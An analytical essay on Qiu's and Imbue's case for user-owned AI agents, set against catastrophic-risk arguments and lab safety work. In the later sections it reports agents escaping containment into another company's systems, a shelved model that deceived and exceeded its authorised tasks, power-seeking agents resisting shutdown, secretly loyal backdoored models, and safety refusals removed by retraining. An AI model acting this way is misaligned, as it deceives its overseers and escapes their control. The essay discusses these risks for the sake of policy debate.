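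In AEI's *What Does Agentic AI Mean for Interoperability, User Freedom, and Privacy?* (2025), Boulos recalled that after Cambridge Analytica the big platforms let people download their data, but the files were useless to an ordinary reader. An AI model can now make sense of them easily. He doubted that platforms would open up further without regulation, because they have no real incentive to. He also expected people to tell useful agents more and more about themselves and, even without a central platform, to drift towards something like WeChat, the Chinese app that handles much of its users' daily lives.

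The legal proposals also cover people affected by someone else's agent. Boulos coined Imbue's term "lawless spaces" for this situation. He compares the digital world to a part of town without police, where a robber can take a bag of coins from a customer leaving a bank. He told Qiu that a lender's algorithm could keep rewriting its own rules to reduce defaults. Someone it wrongly refused would be just one data point to the lender and would have nobody to appeal to. Qiu said people in this situation lack "legibility" and "levers", meaning they can't see what is happening and have no way to change it.

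In her essay, Qiu calls for protection from agents that try to get people addicted, distort their beliefs or subtly influence what they buy. Advertisers and politicians have always tried to influence people, and Qiu does not say which kinds of influence a law should forbid.

In *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*, Boulos (2025) announced that Imbue had joined Anthropic, Intuit and four other companies to launch the Agentic Futures Initiative, which works on policy for AI agents in Washington. Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor's *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* that a lobbying firm, Aquia Group, organised the initiative. Boulos told Semafor that he hoped for common protocols that anyone could build on, like those of the early web. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, but it would also benefit if its agents could reach other companies' services, so the members can agree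 on access even if they disagree about whether users should own their agents.

### The personal agents of 2026

In April 2026, Qiu forecast that agents would begin to represent people by about the end of the year, which was about right. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September. It opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

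An agent that writes to people and spends money in someone's name already represents that person in practice. Whether it serves their interests depends on the terms of the service. A subscriber would want to know whether sellers can pay to influence its purchases, whether the company uses the contents of connected accounts for advertising, and whether the agent's memory can move to a rival. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which makes Qiu's worry more plausible but doesn't prove that Muse steers anyone. The sign-ups also show how large a lead an established company has over the makers of open agents.

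### Would open agents spread power?

Those 10 million people may prefer convenience. Qiu often hears the objection that nobody wants to modify their software, and she told Boulos it had changed how she explains her aim. She now describes the ability to modify software as only a means to her goal, which is that "software should not control me, ever". Boulos suspects people seem uninterested because they have had so few choices.

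Qiu can also argue that people benefit from open agents they never use, because a platform that fears losing some customers has to treat all of them better. This argument works for a service that treats everyone alike, but a personalised agent could identify the users who are likely to leave and serve them well while exploiting the rest. People who prefer convenience would then need legal protection, or a way of leaving that takes no skill.

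Competition may provide some of that discipline, since Dots and Muse compete with each other and with an agent from the start-up Instinct. It works best when people can switch. Tech Policy Press gives the example of OpenClaw, an open agent project that keeps a user's data and connections when the user changes the underlying model. OpenAI has since hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger.

The law could also make agents loyal to users who don't own them. Clients don't own their lawyers and can't rewrite their reasoning, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends such fiduciary duties for agents that do the work of human representatives, along with audits and interoperability rules. Legal duties would suit people who don't want to manage software, but they rely on courts and auditors detecting disloyalty,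 and a slight bias in which hotels an agent suggests would be hard to prove. Ownership and legal duties could work together, and Qiu's essay allows for both.

Open agents also depend on models that somebody else trained. On Product Hunt, Imbue advertised mngr as a tool for running "Claude agents", and Claude is Anthropic's closed model. If Anthropic raised its prices or refused a customer, the open code around the model would not help until the user switched to another model. Switching is easier than it used to be. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

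For most everyday tasks, independence is worth a three-month delay. But few people own hardware that can run a model near the frontier, so most would have to rent computing power from another company. Open-weight models also come from large firms, which can stop releasing them, although copies already downloaded will keep working. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), an academic case for user-controlled agents, therefore calls for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own, a demand that Qiu's essay lacks.

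Even if everyone had a loyal agent, some people would have better ones, and more of them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in the quality and number of people's agents from whether they have one at all. For example, a tenant's agent might negotiate one lease a year with a landlord whose agents negotiate ten thousand. The landlord's agents would have learned what tenants in each street will accept, and the landlord could pay for more computing time on each deal. The tenant would be better off than without an agent, but might still lose ground if the landlord's agents improved faster.

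Qiu told Decoder that automated video interviews save the employer time while each applicant spends as long as before. She wants people to have agents so that they can "scale themselves" too. Access to data would narrow the gap between a tenant and a landlord, but it would not give the tenant the landlord's money or another flat to move to.

Imbue sells the kind of software Qiu recommends, advertising its products as "honest software in your control", and the access rights it lobbies for would help tools like Bouncer. This commercial interest is a reason to check Imbue's claims about rival platforms, but it doesn't affect whether the argument about lock-in is sound.

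Imbue's own products can be held to the same standard. Bouncer's code is open, and Imbue's *Bouncer* explains how users can choose a model that runs on their own device or one from another company, including Anthropic. By default, Bouncer sends posts to Imbue's servers, so users who never open the settings rely on Imbue much as they would on any other platform. Imbue is working to change this. Its *Bouncer leveraging local compute to detect AI slop* describes a model that runs entirely on the user's phone and detects AI-written posts in about 120 milliseconds on an iPhone 18. This model is slightly less accurate than the version on Imbue's servers, but the company considers that acceptable in exchange for keeping the work on the device.

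## Where Qiu differs from catastrophic-risk arguments and from safety work led by AI labs

Qiu has said little in public about human extinction, superintelligence or proposals to pause AI development. By late November 2026, Imbue's Substack listed only one essay under her name alone, a repost of her 2025 essay. Her fullest remarks on AI takeover take up a few minutes of her 2025 conversation with Boulos. Most of the contrast with catastrophic-risk arguments therefore has to be inferred from what she emphasises, and her silence about a proposal does not show that she opposes it.

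### What she has said

Qiu told Boulos that the public conversation about AI was "really weird", according to Imbue's transcript. She described one chief executive who expects to replace everyone's jobs but thinks this is acceptable because the company is distributing intelligence. Another worries that AI will kill everyone, but also promises tutors and new medicines.

Qiu prefers to group AI's harms by how they come about. AI can empower actors who do damage, move power from workers to owners of capital, make automated systems harder to resist, and leave people feeling helpless. She puts AI takeover in the first group, along with terrorism and authoritarian governments, because in each case an actor gains power and uses it against people.

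The grouping suggests two kinds of response. One is to keep dangerous actors from gaining power, for example through safety research or know-your-customer laws, which make businesses check who their customers are. The other is to make the world harder to damage, perhaps by watching for the creation of dangerous biological material or by inventing a universal antiviral. Qiu thought people already discussed this group of problems well, and stressed that it was only one of four. She did not say how likely a takeover was.

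Boulos said the AI safety community had done "a great disservice" by talking so much about runaway systems, which he called an "incredibly low probability event". He argued that nobody spends millions of dollars on a system to let it go, so autonomous systems will act for an owner, as military targeting systems already do. Qiu agreed that people can delegate their power to software, but she did not endorse his estimate. She had just said that AI may be the first technology that is "its own power in a way", which is closer to the worry he dismissed.

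The line "AI isn't here to take over" is not Qiu's own verdict on takeover, though it opens Imbue's *Human agency vs. “agentic” AI* (2025), the company's page about her appearance on Robert Wright's NonZero podcast. The text on that page names a different host, Rana el Kaliouby, and Masters of Scale uses the same words to promote el Kaliouby's interview with Qiu. Wright's listing for the actual NonZero episode, *Human Agency vs "Agentic” AI* (2025), includes chapters on a "Wall-E world", after the film in which machines look after idle humans, and on "the road to AI serfdom". Another chapter title attributes to Qiu the view that "takeoff has already begun", where takeoff usually means a rapid rise in AI capability that feeds on itself. The titles show what she and Wright discussed, but not how dangerous she thought it was.

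Qiu also discussed the Wall-E theme with Boulos, saying that people who lose their power end up "in the best case, infantilized". She cited research by Lisa Kahn showing that people who graduate in a recession earn less for the rest of their lives. For her, a future in which everyone survives in comfort could still be a failure. Someone who works mainly on preventing extinction might agree but would put survival first, because people can win back lost freedoms only if they are alive.

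### "Control", "runaway" and "aligned"

Qiu uses several terms from AI safety research to describe different problems. In that research, the control problem is how to keep control of AI systems that may become more capable than people. According to Imbue's transcript, Qiu told Decoder that apps inside ChatGPT would have "plenty of safeguards" but that these would not solve "the control problem". She meant users' control of their digital environments, a problem that would remain even if OpenAI had complete control over every app.

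Qiu calls a social media feed "a runaway AI agent in a way" because users cannot direct it, even when it keeps them up scrolling until two in the morning. Most safety researchers would not call it runaway, because the feed is doing what its company built it to do, and the company can change it or switch it off.

Qiu calls an agent aligned when it is aligned to the person it belongs to. This rules out an assistant that secretly works for advertisers, but not one that helps its owner write scam messages. Qiu came close to addressing this problem when Boulos compared an app that counts his calories with a military targeting system. She said people might want more systems under their own control that "ideally don't affect other people too much". User control works well under that condition because the person who can correct the agent is also the one harmed by its mistakes.

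Qiu thinks developers remain responsible for their technology after people start using it. Field suggested on Decoder that OpenAI was in some ways not responsible for what people did with Sora's videos once the videos had left the app. Qiu replied that in a way it was, and that technologists should be "ethically, morally responsible" for how what they build affects society. Makers of open software would find this standard hard to meet. OpenAI can withdraw a feature from Sora, but a developer who publishes an agent's code can't recall the copies, and anyone can delete the safeguards. Field had noticed that people were already sharing ways to remove Sora's watermarks. Qiu did not say what her principle requires of someone who publishes an open agent.

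### Agents that nobody controls

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, a group that included five Nobel laureates called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety, they wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely.

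Catastrophic-risk arguments are partly about the possibility that a capable agent could escape everyone's control. Developers train an agent rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn something slightly different from what they intended. More money, computing power and access help with almost any goal, so an agent might seek them and resist people who try to stop it. If it were also better than people at planning and persuasion, they might notice too late to stop it.

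Michael Nielsen is a researcher at the Astera Institute, which led Imbue's 2023 funding round. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) answers the usual objections. He argues that developers have a commercial reason to build agents with their own drives, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with them. As evidence that people will hand great power to machines, he cites Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were killed. He doesn't think people could simply switch such systems off, any more than they could now switch off Facebook, because society comes to depend on them and powerful interests defend them.

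Agents have already escaped their developers' control on a much smaller scale. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. According to the legal research group LawAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain agents. These incidents show that agents can cross boundaries that expert developers set for them, but not that an agent could take over a country.

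They are also awkward for Qiu's position. OpenAI owned the models it was testing, ran them on its own terms and could change them as it liked. It had nearly everything she wants users to have, and the agents still escaped. Ownership gives someone the right to correct an agent, but they also have to notice the problem in time. An ordinary user has less expertise than OpenAI, and the limits of human review apply to both.

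A defender could reply that these were failures of central control, at companies that ask the public to trust them with the most powerful systems. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that an institution that controls access to the most advanced AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". The defender could add that many modest agents, each with access to one person's accounts, are safer than one model with access to everybody's. A fault that sends a hundred wrong emails from one person's agent might send a billion from a service with 10 million users.

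That reply works best if the open agents run on different models. If most of them use the same two or three, they share the same faults, whoever owns the code around them. The reply also works only while open agents remain limited. In *Import AI 443* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He points out that once open-weight models can support such agents, people's ability to control them through proprietary platforms "drops to zero". The agents would then spread as far as the available computing power allowed.

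### Tools in attackers' hands

Widely available tools also help people who want to do harm. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but were not a new kind of attack. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

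User control doesn't stop such an attacker, who can see, change and own the agent and is satisfied with it. Protection has to come from other measures, such as those on Qiu's own list of responses. Better security would make the targets harder to damage. Know-your-customer checks could apply to companies that rent out computing power or make DNA to order, though not to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. A defender could also point to the resold access as evidence that closed models don't keep attackers out either, although a company that keeps its model closed has a chance to notice an attacker and close the account.

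For cyberattacks, then, wide access may be tolerable, because defenders get the same tools and can repair the damage. The argument is weaker for harms that nobody can repair. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they knew how to make one. If 5,000 specialists know how, there is about a one in 200 chance that such a person is among them. If 10 million people have an agent that can tell them how, about ten such people are likely to be among them.

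Nielsen makes this the centre of his argument. Nobody knows whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most of humanity, but very capable AI would make it much more likely that someone finds one. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps only until someone trains the refusals away. He cites a 2023 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it would give far more help with making pandemic agents. Militaries and people who object to any restriction on knowledge will also want models that don't refuse.

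Nielsen concludes that the basic danger is the power AI confers, whether people or machines use it, so whether machines go rogue matters less than both sides of the debate assume. Even if Boulos is right that runaway systems are very unlikely, he has answered only part of the case for catastrophic risk. Nielsen thinks many people mistakenly reject the whole risk because they find rogue machines implausible.

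Qiu and Nielsen both begin their arguments with power, and Nielsen shares Qiu's doubts about leaving safety to the labs. He says the market supplies alignment work anyway, because customers want well-behaved products. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, which set off a race to build stronger systems. Nielsen therefore prefers work that strengthens institutions, governance and defences outside the companies.

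But the same premise counts against spreading AI freely. If the danger lies in the power, giving everyone more of it increases the danger, however loyal the agents are. Nielsen only tentatively favours open-source models. He thinks outsiders can test them more thoroughly than closed ones, but he sees trade-offs and points out that they still concentrate power among people with technical skills. Qiu could accept a limit without giving up her main position. Nobody needs help with virology to control their own feed, email or medical forms, so a model for personal agents could leave such knowledge out. She has not said where she would set the limit.

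### What the labs had promised by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

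This decision protected the users Qiu has in mind. A personal agent that deceives its owner is useless to them, even if they own all the code around it. Few users could have found the fault themselves, because finding it takes many controlled tests, preferably before millions of people connect their accounts. Open agents that run on the labs' models therefore depend on this work. But OpenAI wrote the standard and made the decision, and it could have released the model if it had judged the risk differently.

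Some people inside the labs want governments to take over part of that judgement. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger TheZvi thought this distinction let people support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it should start now.

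Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

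The White House has so far obtained voluntary commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

These measures deal with models that deceive people, exceed their instructions or have dangerous skills. They leave the companies to decide whose interests an agent serves when those interests conflict. An assistant could pass every safety test and still steer its users or make it hard for them to leave. Auditors could check for steering and lock-in, but only if the standard included them.

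Qiu has her own reason to want more time. She told Boulos that she did not expect AI to automate all jobs within ten years but found fifty plausible. Tools that make workers more capable might slow the shift of power to capital, "perhaps enough" for laws and morals to catch up. Her hope that people would grow their own software also depended partly on slower timelines. Coding agents have improved quickly since then, so rules like Amodei's might help her project.

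In *We need legal protections from AI’s risks*, an op-ed for The Hill from the early years of chatbots, Boulos proposes relying mainly on the law. He compares AI with the risky mortgages that led to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders made large profits and other people bore the losses. He rejects laws that try to make AI systems safe, because "you can't make AI inherently safe", any more than a car or a power drill. He would instead ban some harmful uses, such as unjustified government surveillance, and give people a right to an explanation of important automated decisions. Developers above a certain size would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for misuse of their products even if they had not been careless. Companies could get some protection by registering uncertain uses and accepting government oversight.

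Boulos's drill comparison goes too far, since drill makers test their products and fit guards, and OpenAI's tests kept a deceptive model from the public. Liability would give companies a reason to do more of this, but a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the harm would justify. Strict liability might also discourage large firms from releasing open-weight models, because they can't monitor what people do with the copies. That would make it harder for open agents to become independent of the closed labs. Boulos does not discuss open models in the op-ed.

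### Shared worries about concentrated power

Many people who work on catastrophic risk share Qiu's main concern. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, counts AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. It ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first, and argues that some of the conditions for such a takeover would help people who control AI systems seize power. It also shares Qiu's worry that governments will neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need.

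The profile includes an invented scenario that takes Qiu's fear of steered users much further. In it, a council of officials and AI executives runs the strongest American systems by 2032. The president tries to block a merger between two AI companies, and the council's economic models predict disaster if he succeeds. Citizens consult their personal AI advisers, which usually run on less advanced models from the same two companies, and the advisers argue persuasively for the merger. Citizens with open agents could at least ask a model from another source. This is a better argument for Qiu's proposal than her examples of sponsored products.

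Concern about power now also exists inside a leading lab. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball writes that OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team will study how to restructure a free society so that it preserves "individual rights and agency" as AI transforms it. He says the post gives his own views, not the company's.

The agreement does not extend to superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that concentration of power is a separate concern from existential risk, and he questioned whether it makes sense to talk of controlling a superintelligence. If nobody can control one, it matters little who owns it. Qiu's argument about who should be in control assumes that somebody will be.

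80,000 Hours also lists arguments against working on the problem. One is that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI, since fewer developers might mean less of a race and fewer chances for misuse. The organization warns that badly executed efforts could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

Labs would have to carry out some of the remedies the paper presents as most promising. The paper warns that a company could train a model to be secretly loyal to a few people, and that later models would inherit the loyalty until governments and armies depended on them. It recommends auditing models' alignment and tightening security to stop company insiders from tampering. Someone running an open agent on such a model could read all of the agent's code and find nothing wrong, because the loyalty would be in the model's parameters.
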